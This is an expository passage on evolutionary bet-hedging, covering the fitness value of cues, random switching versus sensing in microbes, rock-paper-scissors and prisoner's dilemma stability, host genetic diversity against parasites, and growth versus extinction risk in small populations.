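Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a paper also titled *The fitness value of information*, proved that a shared cue never adds more than its mutual information, whatever the offspring numbers. A condensed version of their argument compares two genotypes. One uses the cue. The other ignores it and every year produces the average of the cue-user's mixtures, weighted by how often each occurs. If cue c occurs with probability P(c), then a share P(c) of the second genotype's young are the same mixture that the cue-user makes after c. Let Q(c|e) be the share of the second genotype's offspring that these young produce in condition e. In a year with cue c and condition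 e, the cue-user does Q(c|e)/P(c) times as well as the second genotype.

The average logarithm of Q is highest when Q equals the true probability of the cue given the condition, for the same reason that Kelly's gambler does best by betting in proportion to each horse's chance of winning. The cue-user's average logarithmic advantage then reaches its maximum, which is the mutual information between cue and condition.

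A cue reaches this ceiling if the genotype can match its effort to the probabilities of the conditions both with and without the cue. It always can when each form survives in only one condition. When the wrong form survives too, a cue is often worth less. In an example from Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, form 1 leaves 5 offspring in condition 1 and 1 in condition 2, while form 2 leaves 1 in condition 1 and 3 in condition 2. If the conditions are equally likely, the best genotype without a cue grows by a factor of 2.47 a year, and a perfect cue raises this to 3.87. This is a gain of 56%, while the ceiling would allow a doubling.

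Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that a cue is worth nothing if it changes no decision. In the same example, a genotype should produce only form 1 whenever the probability of condition 1 is above 5/7, or 71%. If that condition occurs in 80% of years and a cue is right 55% of the time, the probability of condition 1 is still about 77% when the cue indicates condition 2, so the genotype should ignore the cue.

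### When a sensor ends hedging

In the all-or-nothing example, there is still a reason to hedge even when a cue is right 99% of the time, because a single mistake by the whole population would be fatal. Mistakes in the rainfall example are milder, so even a poor cue is enough to end hedging. The best genotype produces both specialists only if the probability of a dry year is between 39% and 64%. A cue that is right 65% of the time puts that probability at either 65% or 35%, so the best genotype produces only dry specialists when the cue indicates a dry year and only wet specialists when it indicates a wet one.

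This genotype's geometric mean is 0.831, which is 4.5% higher than the hedger's. The largest possible gain from such a cue is 4.7%. The genotype's members all look alike in any one year, but the population's form changes from year to year.

The calculation assumes that everyone receives the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that a signal is worth more on average than its mutual information if each organism senses it separately. Suppose each individual in the all-or-nothing example has its own sensor, which is right 90% of the time independently of the others. Every individual can follow its sensor, because 90% of the population will have the right form every year. The growth factor is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 2.89 for the shared cue. The sensors' errors also keep a few individuals in the other form, so the population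 is diverse without a special mechanism for hedging.

*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) notes that information never lowers fitness if obtaining it takes no resources, but that organisms have to use resources to get it. The ceiling limits how much fitness they can give up for it without a net loss. In the all-or-nothing example, a shared cue that is right 90% of the time raises growth by 44.5%, so a genotype could give up as much as 31% of its offspring to obtain it. In the rainfall example, the cue that is right 65% of the time is worth at most about 4% of offspring.

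### Cells with faulty sensors

Wolf, Vazirani and Arkin (2005), in *Diversity in times of adversity*, worked out which strategy is an ESS for microbes with different kinds of sensor fault. In their main example, cells can take either of two states, and the environment alternates between two conditions that each last about ten generations. Cells in the right state multiply at a rate of 0.3 per generation, and cells in the wrong state decline at a rate of 0.4. A genotype that always stays in one state therefore shrinks by about 5% per generation on average and dies out, as does a mixture of two such genotypes.

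If the cells have no sensor, the ESS is for each cell to switch between the states at random, with a chance of about 10% per generation. At 1%, too few cells are in the right state when the condition changes, and the population still dies out. At 60%, too many cells leave the right state while the condition lasts, and growth slows.

Wolf and colleagues expected any serious fault in a sensor to favour random switching, and were surprised to find that some do not.

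| What the cells can sense | ESS |
| --- | --- |
| Few changes of condition, or changes only after a long delay | Switch at random |
| Changes, but often not what the new condition is | Split between the states after each change, in fixed proportions |
| Changes and, fairly reliably, the new condition | All adopt the state that suits the reading |
| The same, but with many false readings | The same rule with a slow response |

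In the example with ten generations per condition, random switching was best only if cells detected fewer than about 20% of the changes. A genotype that detects a change can redistribute its cells once and then stop, whereas random switching keeps turning well-suited cells into badly suited ones.

The second strategy in the table matters mainly when one condition lasts much longer than the other. Wolf and colleagues give a case in which one condition lasts 50 generations, the other lasts 3, and the sensor identifies the new condition correctly 60% of the time. If the reading indicates the long condition, all cells should adopt the state that suits it. If it indicates the short one, about 40% should still adopt the state for the long condition, in case the reading is wrong.

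When false readings are frequent, a cell that reacts to each one keeps changing state unnecessarily. In Wolf and colleagues' example, a genotype whose cells respond at a rate of 0.3 per generation outgrows one whose cells respond five times as fast. They also found that, without false readings, cells with limited sensing ability do best by devoting all of it to noticing changes rather than identifying the new condition.

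These results depend on the whole population meeting each condition at the same time. When cells moved independently between places with different but constant conditions, cells that never switched outcompeted those that switched at random. Cells in each state did well in the place that suited them, so the population did not need to keep producing both states.

### Random switching or sensing

Kussell and Leibler (2005) showed in *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments* that random switching can beat sensing when conditions change rarely. Cells that switch randomly then do best if they leave each state about as often as the condition that suits it ends.

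A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each condition lasts T generations on average, cells switch state with a small probability k per generation, and cells in the wrong state fall behind the others by a factor of e, or 2.7, in each generation. While a condition lasts, the population loses about k of its growth per generation to switching, and the share of cells in the wrong state settles at about k. When the condition changes, the population has to regrow from that small share, which costs ln(1/k) once every T generations. The average loss per generation is

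k + (1/T) ln(1/k).

Random switching loses the least growth when the switching rate k is 1/T, where T is the number of generations that conditions last. The loss per generation is then (1 + ln T)/T, or about 5.6% when T is 100, 0.8% when T is 1,000 and 0.1% when T is 10,000. Suppose a perfect sensor reduces growth by 1% in every generation, because cells must maintain it even when nothing changes. The sensor is then better than random switching if conditions last less than about 765 generations, and worse if they last longer.

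Wolf and colleagues' simulations fit the same pattern. The best switching rate was about 0.1 when conditions lasted ten generations and 0.001 when they lasted a thousand. When one condition lasted 40 generations and the other 12, the best rates were about 0.01 for leaving the state suited to the longer condition and 0.1 for leaving the other. The rates therefore differed about tenfold, while the durations differed only about threefold.

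Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, show that the best rates match the environment's only if growth is fast compared with the changes in conditions. They split a population's long-run growth rate into two parts. For two conditions A and B and two forms a and b, it is

r = f g_a + (1 − f) g_b + P_A P_B (f_A − f_B) D.

f is the average share of form a over all times, and f_A and f_B are its average shares in conditions A and B. g_a and g_b are the forms' growth rates averaged over the conditions, and P_A and P_B are the proportions of time that each condition lasts. D is the sum, over the two conditions, of the advantage of having the right form. The first two terms add up to the growth rate the population would have if its composition were unrelated to the condition, and Yang and colleagues call them generalism. The last term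 is the gain from tracking, which is positive if form a is more common in condition A than in B.

In one case studied by Yang and colleagues, condition B lasts three times as long as condition A. Form a grows at a rate of 1 in A and −1 in B, and form b does the reverse, so over time b averages 0.5 and a averages −0.5. Conditions change about as fast as the population grows, so the mix of forms has little time to adjust, and the gain from adjusting is too small to justify producing form a. The best rate of switching from b to a is therefore zero, and the whole population ends up as form b. When they made the growth rates a thousand times as large, the best switching rates exactly matched the rates at which the environment changed.

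Their formula also shows that tracking adds little growth when one condition holds almost all the time. Suppose again that each form grows at 1 in its own condition and −1 in the other. If the conditions are equally common, a perfect tracker grows at 1, while a genotype with only one form does not grow. If condition A holds 99% of the time, the tracker still grows at 1, but a genotype that produces only form a grows at 0.98.

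Better tracking also brings diminishing returns in some models. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) held the overall shares of the conditions and forms fixed. Growth then always rose with the mutual information between condition and form, but each further gain in information added less.

### How fast conditions change

When conditions change many times within a lifetime, there is less need for hedging because luck partly averages out. Such conditions are also hard to track. In Yang and colleagues' model with growth rates of 1 and −1, selection can shift a form's share by only about half a percentage point during a condition that lasts one-hundredth of a unit of time.

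When conditions persist for several generations, past conditions can serve as a cue to future ones. If each year has a 90% chance of being like the last, using last year's weather as a cue raises the growth factor in the all-or-nothing example from 2 to 2.89. The cue is less reliable for an organism that must commit earlier. It is right 82% of the time two years ahead and 66% five years ahead, and at five years the growth factor is only 2.11. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (2015) makes the same point about animals that develop gradually. In a variable environment whose conditions tend to persist, cues are usually more reliable closer to the time that matters, which can favour staying flexible until late in development.

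When conditions change very slowly, genetic adaptation can follow them without a sensor or a hedging genotype. Suppose a new condition gives a different asexual genotype a 5% advantage, and that this genotype arises by mutation once in a million births. A population of 10,000 gets one such mutant every 100 generations on average. By Haldane's formula, about one in ten of these mutants escapes early extinction, so the first lasting one takes about 1,000 generations to appear and about 280 more to reach 99% of the population. If conditions last 100 generations, adaptation will usually come too late. If they last 100,000, the best specialist will make up almost the entire population most of the time.

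Large populations can adapt to faster changes. A billion bacteria with the same mutation rate, one in a million, produce about a thousand mutants per generation, so selection can begin at once and the better type reaches 99% in under 400 generations. Ordinary mutation then serves the same purpose as random switching. By the rule k = 1/T, one in a million is also the best switching rate for conditions that last a million generations.

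## Whether the opponent adapts

Parasites and competitors evolve, and selection on them favours whatever does well against the types they meet most often, so a type can lose its advantage by becoming common. A drought, by contrast, does not become more likely when plants evolve to survive it.

### Rock–paper–scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose a win adds w to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts l and a tie changes nothing. No pure strategy is stable. Rock players earn 0 against one another, so a rare paper player, who earns w against them, can invade. Scissors can then invade paper, and rock can invade scissors.

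The obvious candidate for an ESS is to play each move a third of the time. Every strategy earns (w − l)/3 against such a player, so the stability condition decides, as it does for the mixture of Hawks and Doves. If a mutant plays the three moves with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, then

E(mixture, mutant) − E(mutant, mutant) = ½(w − l)[(x₁ − ⅓)² + (x₂ − ⅓)² + (x₃ − ⅓)²].

The sum of squares is positive for every mutant that differs from the residents, so the sign depends only on whether w is larger than l. Two mutants that both play rock too often will frequently tie. A tie is worse than the average contest if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss takes away, and better if a win adds less. The equal mixture is therefore an ESS only if w exceeds l.

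According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the replicator equation gives matching results for a population of three pure types. The table shows how small swings around equal shares change from one cycle to the next.

| Win | Loss | Shares of the three types | Size of each swing compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | return to one third each | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 1 | circle for ever | the same |
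| 1 | 2 | move away from one third each | 3.4 times |

In the last case, each type in turn makes up nearly the whole population, and the others become so rare that a real population would soon lose one of them. A second type would then die out too. If paper disappears first, for example, rock eliminates scissors and only rock remains.

When generations are separate, the cycles widen even if a win adds as much fitness as a loss removes. With a baseline fitness of 5 and w = l = 1, each cycle takes about 55 generations and is about 44% wider than the last. All three types persist only if a win adds sufficiently more fitness than a loss removes, or if something else keeps them from eliminating one another.

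### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive because their versions of the membrane proteins that let the toxin in are altered, but those proteins also take up nutrients, so resistance slows growth. If making the toxin slows growth even more, the three strains form a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. The toxin-producing strain kills the sensitive one, the sensitive one outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant one outgrows the toxin-producing one.

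In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether three such strains could live together. In liquid culture, the resistant strain grew about 1.9 times as fast as the killer and 0.6 times as fast as the sensitive strain. They kept the community in three environments for a week, or about 66 generations, and moved a sample to fresh food every day. They repeated the experiment three times in each environment.

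For one set of plates, the biologists pressed the bacteria onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto it, which preserved the pattern of the colonies. All three strains stayed abundant. Photographs showed patches of resistant bacteria advancing into patches of killers, and killers into patches of sensitive bacteria. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and then the killer became undetectable, and only the resistant strain remained. The same happened on plates pressed onto the velvet several times at different angles, which suggests that mixing, rather than the liquid, caused the other two strains to decline.

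Mixing brings the killer strain into contact with sensitive bacteria everywhere. Once the sensitive strain is gone, nothing holds back the resistant one. On an undisturbed plate, a strain can spread only at the edges of its patch, and it loses ground along one edge while gaining along another. The experiment ended after a week because the sensitive strain had begun to produce resistant mutants, so it does not show how long the three strains would coexist. In the biologists' computer model, the three coexisted for at least 10,000 generations over a wide range of conditions when interactions were local, but never when they were not.

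Some movement may help types coexist. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) modelled mobile bacteria and animals and found that mobility can either support coexistence or endanger it. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* describes a study by Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley that suggested a similar game among *E. coli* in the intestines of mice, but other researchers were not convinced.

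### Side-blotched lizards

The best-known animal example is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take over large territories with many females and can dominate blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which works against yellow males. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings, which works best in the large territories of orange males. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively applied an ESS model to field data on the three types in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996).

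In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two alleles behind the colours, although biologists had for decades modelled one gene with three. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange version of a stretch of DNA that regulates one gene. Of the 45 blue males, 42 had at least one copy of the blue version, as did 16 of the 20 yellow males, which had no version of their own. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue version becomes blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not.

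Fourteen years of field counts support the idea that blue and yellow males share a genotype. If so, the two colours should become common together as orange declines, which is what happened. With three alleles, an increase in any one colour would tend to reduce both of the others.

The new genetics also makes the game more stable. Corl and colleagues simulated 1,000 generations in populations of 100 lizards. The three-allele system lost an allele in 91% of the simulations, but a two-allele system in which 40% of the males with the blue genotype turned yellow lost one in only 3%. Some versions of the two-allele model cycled about every six generations, close to the five-year cycles in the field, while the three-allele model took 44 generations. So part of the diversity that rock–paper–scissors preserves here is within one genotype. That diversity may also explain how the game began, because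 two genotypes alone would not last if one always beat the other.

### Repeated games

An opponent can also respond during an encounter. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better if the players meet once, but a player that expects to meet the same partner again can base its next move on the partner's last one. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held among strategies submitted by game theorists.

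Suppose that in each round, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the expected total for the strategy on the left.

| Payoff to | against Tit for Tat | against Always Cooperate | against Always Defect |
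| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for Tat | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Always Cooperate | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 12 | 30 | 10 |

A rare defector among Tit for Tat players gets 12 while they get 20, so it cannot invade. But Always Cooperate earns exactly as much as Tit for Tat against either strategy, because both always cooperate when there are no defectors. Tit for Tat is therefore not an ESS, and unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. Under the replicator equation, what happens when a few defectors then appear depends on how common the unconditional cooperators have become.

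| Always Cooperate's share | Fate of a few defectors |
| --- | --- |
| Below 44% | They die out |
| 50% | They rise to about 1%, then die out |
| 80% | They rise to about 65%, then Tit for Tat recovers |
| Above 89% | They take over |

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because a neutral mutant lets in a strategy that could not have entered alone. Indirect invasion can also lead from defection back to cooperation. Among defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its opponent (Suspicious Tit for Tat) does as well as they do, and can spread by chance. A rare strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent gets 8.1 against a defector, less than the 10 that defectors get from each other, but 18 against Suspicious Tit for Tat, which returns its cooperation. It can invade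 once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up about 19% of the population.

No strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can meet either ESS condition. However common a strategy is, another one behaves identically until someone makes a move that never occurs in the population, so the two earn the same. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that such a neutral mutant can gain an advantage if other mutants keep appearing and the game is likely enough to continue.

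Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is an example. It does as well as Tit for Tat until Suspicious Tit for Tat appears. Tit for Tat punishes the opening defection, so the two players alternate defections and Tit for Tat totals 14.2. Tit for Two Tats keeps cooperating and gets 18. A small, steady supply of suspicious mutants is therefore enough to help Tit for Two Tats spread, even though the mutants do worse than the residents. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the conclusion from pure strategies to those that choose their moves at random.

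### Errors, simplicity and the size of the invading group

Game theorists have tried weaker definitions of stability. Tit for Tat, like Retaliator in the simulated animal fights, is neutrally stable. But so are infinitely many other strategies, both cooperative and uncooperative, so we can't use neutral stability to predict which will prevail. García and van Veelen also consider a stricter definition that requires a strategy to resist indirect invasions, but no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets it.

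Mistakes remove many of the ties. If players sometimes defect by accident, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate no longer behave alike, since only Tit for Tat retaliates. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for Tat fails this test because it retaliates after its partner's accidental defection, and the two then take turns defecting. The player that retaliates first earns 15.8, but would earn 20 by forgiving the accident.

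A rule called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from such accidents. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After one accidental defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. But a steady defector can exploit Pavlov, which tries cooperating again every second round. With the payoffs above, the defector gets 20.5 from Pavlov players, who get 20 from one another, so defectors can invade. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 2.5 instead of 3, the defector would get only 17.9.

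*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reports that it took about fifteen years and a series of papers to establish that no strategy is evolutionarily stable. Later work shows that this result depends on players never making mistakes. If every move has a small, fixed chance of being the opposite of what the strategy prescribes, three of the strategies that remember only the last round can be ESSs. Always Defect is an ESS whatever the payoffs. Pavlov is one for some payoffs, and so is Grudge, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.

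Another way to break ties is in favour of the simpler rule. This helps defection, as Volij (2001) shows in *In defense of DEFECT*. Always Cooperate needs no memory, so it replaces Tit for Tat when they earn the same, and defectors then replace it. Always Defect is the only ESS under this assumption, because no rule is simpler and no rule does better against it. Whether ties favour simpler rules in nature depends on whether memory reduces fitness.

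The size of the invading group also matters. Always Defect resists rare mutants here, but Tit for Tat spreads among defectors if it starts with more than one-ninth of the population. If games lasted 100 rounds on average, about 1% would be enough. The invaders can be rarer still if they tend to meet one another. In the ten-round game, they spread if more than one in eleven of their games is against another Tit for Tat player.

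### What persists when strategies keep changing

García and van Veelen simulated the process with strategies of unlimited complexity. Mutations could add or delete parts of a strategy, so any rule their computer could represent had some chance of arising. In a typical run with 512 players, cooperation and defection repeatedly replaced each other. They argue that more sophisticated strategies cannot prevent this, and that the way mutation explores new strategies matters more.

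Mutation rates were decisive in the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). Each player meets a random partner for a long repeated game, then compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. With some probability, it instead mutates, adopting a new strategy at random. In one prisoner's dilemma, the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit to the other player, which makes cooperation very hard to sustain.

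| Mutation rate per player | 1,000 players under strong selection |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.01% | More time in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.5% to 5% | Nearly all the time in cooperation |
| Above 5% | Nearly all the time in between |

A low mutation rate keeps the population defecting for a long time, because it has to wait for mutants that can start cooperation. A very high rate overwhelms selection. Rates in between can also protect cooperation, which usually collapses when the players who return favours drift towards forgiving everything, as in the example of Tit for Tat. In a large population with many mutants, a varied community of cooperative strategies slows this drift, but in a population of 100, more mutation shortens the cooperative periods.

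In these simulations, a changing mix of strategies therefore sustains cooperation, rather than one unbeatable rule. With strategies that remember two rounds, populations of 1,000 reached the highest possible average payoff in all 289 games Nowak tested. With a memory of one round, they usually fell short of it in games of the Hawk–Dove type. In most of these games, the two players together do best if one cooperates while the other defects, and they can swap roles either every round or only after long stretches. The populations tended to evolve rules that swap after long stretches, and less efficient versions of these rules then replaced the efficient one. The efficient rule that swaps every round could not invade after that. The mutation rates that work well, about one new strategy per hundred players in each generation, are very high for genes but more plausible for people who experiment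 and copy one another. Nowak's mutants also tend to have clear-cut rules, because he drew many of their probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1.

### Why parasites target the common host

Parasites adapt to hosts over generations. Suppose each strain of a parasite can infect only one type of host, and an infection causes four new ones when every host is susceptible. In a population where 60% of hosts are type A and 10% are type B, each infection by the strain that infects A causes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 new ones, so that strain spreads. Each infection by the strain that infects B causes only 0.4, so that strain dies out. Type A is then infected more because it is common, which gives rarer types an advantage. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, this pressure helps explain why many species reproduce sexually and so keep producing new combinations of genes.

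Suppose the population contains six host types in equal numbers. Each strain then causes only 4/6 = 0.67 new infections per infected host, so none can spread, even if every type has a matching strain. In a uniform population, the matching strain would cause four. Unlike spreading risk over wet and dry years, mixing host types reduces the total damage.

How well diversity protects the hosts depends on how specialised the parasite is. A strain that infects three of the six types causes two new infections and spreads. One that infects all six spreads as if the hosts were identical.

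### Bacteria with many immune memories

*The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* (van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues, 2016) tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and a virus that kills it. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of viral DNA and uses them to recognise and destroy matching viruses. A virus can escape recognition by a stored piece if it has a single mutation in the matching part of its DNA. Different cells store different pieces, so a mutation that defeats one cell's defence usually fails against another's.

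Researchers isolated 48 clones that had each acquired immunity to the virus, and built populations containing equal shares of 1, 6, 12, 24 or 48 clones. They mixed each population in equal parts with a rival strain that resists the virus through a change to its surface, added a billion viruses and followed the cultures for three days. They varied the number of replicates so that every clone was equally represented at each level of diversity.

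| Clones in the population | Replicates | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | Virus stayed abundant in 44 |
| 6 or 12 | 8 each | Virus persisted less as diversity rose |
| 24 | 6 | No escape mutants detected |
| 48 | 6 | Virus quickly died out, no escape mutants detected |

The virus evolved to overcome the bacteria's immunity within two days in 43 of the 48 single-clone populations. An escape mutant in a single-clone culture can infect half the cells. In the 48-clone culture, where each clone makes up about one cell in a hundred, nearly all the mutant's offspring attach to cells that destroy them. A smaller virus population also produces fewer new mutants.

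When the virus was present, single clones declined relative to the surface-resistant rival, while populations of six or more clones increased relative to it. Without the virus, diversity made no significant difference.

A varied population is also more likely to include one exceptionally good clone, which could explain its success without any benefit from mixing. Van Houte and colleagues therefore compared each mixture with its best member grown alone. The mixtures still did better, with a growth advantage of about 50% in competition with the rival. Most crop mixtures do less well than this, and a wheat mixture often fails to match its best variety.

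The virus can also evolve a defence that works against every clone, and some viruses carry a gene that blocks the CRISPR system itself. When van Houte and colleagues added such a gene to their virus, the virus persisted however many clones the bacteria had, and it wiped out 48-clone populations about as readily as single clones. Any single immune memory soon became useless once it was common, but a mixture of memories helped only while the virus could not defeat them all at once.

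These were young laboratory cultures, and biologists do not know how much CRISPR contributes to the defence of wild bacteria.

### Farmed, experimental and wild hosts

Crop mixtures, such as the rice grown to control blast in Yunnan, are one case of a wider pattern. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies comparing parasites in more and less genetically diverse host populations.

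| Host populations | Studies | Average relationship with parasites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop experiments | 55 | About 50% fewer in diverse populations (95% interval 42% to 58%) |
| Other experiments | 24 | About 18% fewer (1% to 32%) |
| Wild populations | 22 | Correlation of −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.15) |

The interval for crops comes from averaging over 235 experiments. Averaging over the 55 studies instead gives a reduction of 42%. The difference between crops and other hosts may reflect plant breeding, which often bases a variety's resistance on a single gene. Breeders also know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose complementary ones. But most crop studies concerned cereals and fungi, and very few experiments have tested other plants, so the difference may partly reflect which species researchers chose.

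Diversity may protect wild populations even where surveys find no correlation between diversity and parasites. If parasites attack common types, populations that have suffered many parasites may become more diverse, which can hide the protective effect in a survey. Gibson and Nguyen found a clear negative correlation of −0.54 among threatened species, although few surveys covered them. Small populations may be less able to evolve a varied defence, which would leave only the protective effect visible.

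Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, analysed 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. On average, parasites did worse in more diverse populations by 0.29 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.54 to 0.76 for parasites that infect a single host species and 0.23 to 0.42 for those that infect several, though the reduction for the second group could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a mixture protects best against a specialised opponent, although the number of species a parasite infects is only a rough guide to how many genotypes it can infect within one species.

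Parasite diversity matters too. A uniform host population may be fully susceptible or fully resistant to a single strain, so the outcome is hard to predict. If there are many strains, one can probably infect it. Paplauskas therefore expected host diversity to make epidemics more predictable when the parasites were uniform and less so when they were varied. For single-host parasites, the results pointed in those directions, and the difference between the two cases was significant. But nearly all the data on uniform parasites came from laboratories and most of the data on varied ones came from the field, so the setting could explain some of the difference.

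## Whether winning means growing fastest or avoiding extinction

In a large population, the genotype with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually outnumbers its rivals, but a small population may die out long before that happens. The "best" mixture can therefore mean the one that grows fastest in the long run, the one least likely to be extinct by a given date, or the one that selection produces, and these often differ.

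### Eggs in two habitats

*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) compares growth with survival in a model of the cabbage butterfly. A female divides her eggs between a good habitat, where grazing animals sometimes destroy them, and a poor but safe one. In the good habitat, numbers multiply by 5 in two years out of three and by 0.005 in the third. In the safe habitat, they multiply by 0.7 every year.

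The last column of the table gives the chance that, after twenty years, the population is below one-hundredth of its starting size.

| Eggs in the risky habitat | Bad year | Good year | Geometric mean | Chance of near-extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 41% | 0.42 | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.4% |
| 62% | 0.27 | 3.37 | 1.45 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.005 | 5 | 0.50 | 70% |

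A population confined to either habitat would die out, but one that uses both can grow. It grows fastest with 62% of its eggs in the risky habitat, but Okabe and Yoshimura find that 41% is better for long-term survival.

Their criterion follows from how random growth adds up. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of yearly growth. After t years, the logarithm of population size has changed by about μt on average, with a standard deviation of σ√t. The chance that it has fallen below some fixed low level then depends mainly on μ√t/σ, so the safest strategy over a long period is the one with the highest μ/σ, while the strategy with the highest geometric mean is the one with the highest μ. Moving from 62% to 41% lowers μ from 0.37 to 0.31 but lowers σ proportionally more, from 1.19 to 0.84, raising μ/σ.

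The two goals can differ even more in gambling. To make his capital grow fastest, Kelly's gambler, whose tips are right 60% of the time, should stake 20% of it on each bet. By Okabe and Yoshimura's criterion he should not bet at all, because μ/σ rises as the stake shrinks. Not betting makes sense if he only wants to avoid ruin, but his capital will never grow.

### Populations made of whole individuals

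If a model multiplies a population by a positive factor every year, the population never reaches zero. Real populations can go extinct because they consist of whole individuals. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, therefore simulated populations that started with 100 individuals, using two models. In the first, each individual's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution whose average depends on that year's conditions. In the second, each individual leaves zero, one or two offspring, and the chance of leaving none is always 30%. A bad year in the second model therefore lowers the chance of leaving two offspring without raising the chance of leaving none.

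In one comparison, all the populations had a geometric mean of 0.95 and multiplied by 0.8 in bad years. For example, a population can reach 0.95 by multiplying by 1.0 in 77% of years, or by 1.2 in 42% of years. Populations with larger fluctuations survived to generation 100 more often, so the geometric mean alone did not determine survival.

Fluctuations help here because every population with a geometric mean below 1 eventually goes extinct, and only a run of good years can delay this. Another comparison used two populations with a geometric mean of 0.775, one multiplying by 0.75 or 0.8 with equal probability and the other by 0.5 or 1.2. Even if every year were good, the steadier population's expected size after thirty generations would be only 0.12 individuals. The more variable population's expected size would still be at least one if 19 or more of the thirty years were good, which has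 a probability of about 10%. In the simulations, the more variable population was more likely to survive from about generation 15 onwards.

For a population that would otherwise grow, such as the butterflies that use both habitats, fluctuations are a danger instead.

The best way to avoid extinction also depends on the time span. In a milder two-habitat example, the risky habitat multiplies the population by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third, while the safe one multiplies it by 0.98. The geometric mean is highest, at 1.0035, with about 85% of offspring in the risky habitat. The simulations by Okabe and colleagues also favoured a split between the habitats, but the split most likely to prevent extinction changed with the generation at which they counted survivors. A population that stayed entirely in the safe habitat would have an expected size of 67 after twenty generations,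 so it is in little danger over that time, but its expected size would fall to 0.2 after 300 generations.

Their most striking result comes from an example very similar to the rainfall one. A hedging genotype, which produced equal numbers of dry and wet specialists, survived more often than the wet specialist for the first 30 generations. After generation 40, the wet specialist survived more often, although its geometric mean is lower (0.775 against 0.795). The difference in survival was so small that it took a million simulations to establish. By generation 40, the expected size of the hedging populations had fallen to 0.01, so no more than about 1% of them could still be alive.

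This reversal depends on treating the fitnesses as actual growth factors, so that every population shrinks. If every genotype left 30% more offspring, the hedging genotype would grow by about 3 or 4% every year, while the wet specialist would still shrink by 22% in each dry year. Competition between them would not change, because it depends only on relative fitness. Extinction depends on absolute numbers, so a ranking by survival can change when all genotypes become more fertile by the same factor. Okabe and colleagues simulated each genotype alone, so their results concern which population lasts longest, not which genotype displaces the other.

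### What evolves when the population can die out

In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, the physicists Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis added competition and mutation. Their populations hold at most 100 individuals, and when a birth would exceed that limit, a randomly chosen individual dies. Conditions switch at random between favourable and harsh, each lasting one unit of time on average. There are two forms:

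- The fast form reproduces at a rate of 1 in favourable conditions and dies at a rate of 1 in harsh ones.
- The slow form, like a dormant bacterium, reproduces at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1.

Each individual keeps its form for life. Its genotype sets the probability that each of its offspring will be fast.

The physicists first gave every individual the same genotype and allowed no mutation. Growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were fast, and extinction was rarest when almost none were. They then let one birth in a thousand produce a genotype with a new, random probability of having fast offspring. The average genotype that evolved was between the one that grew fastest and the one least likely to go extinct, and the starting genotype made little difference. When they allowed larger populations, the evolved share of fast offspring approached 80%.

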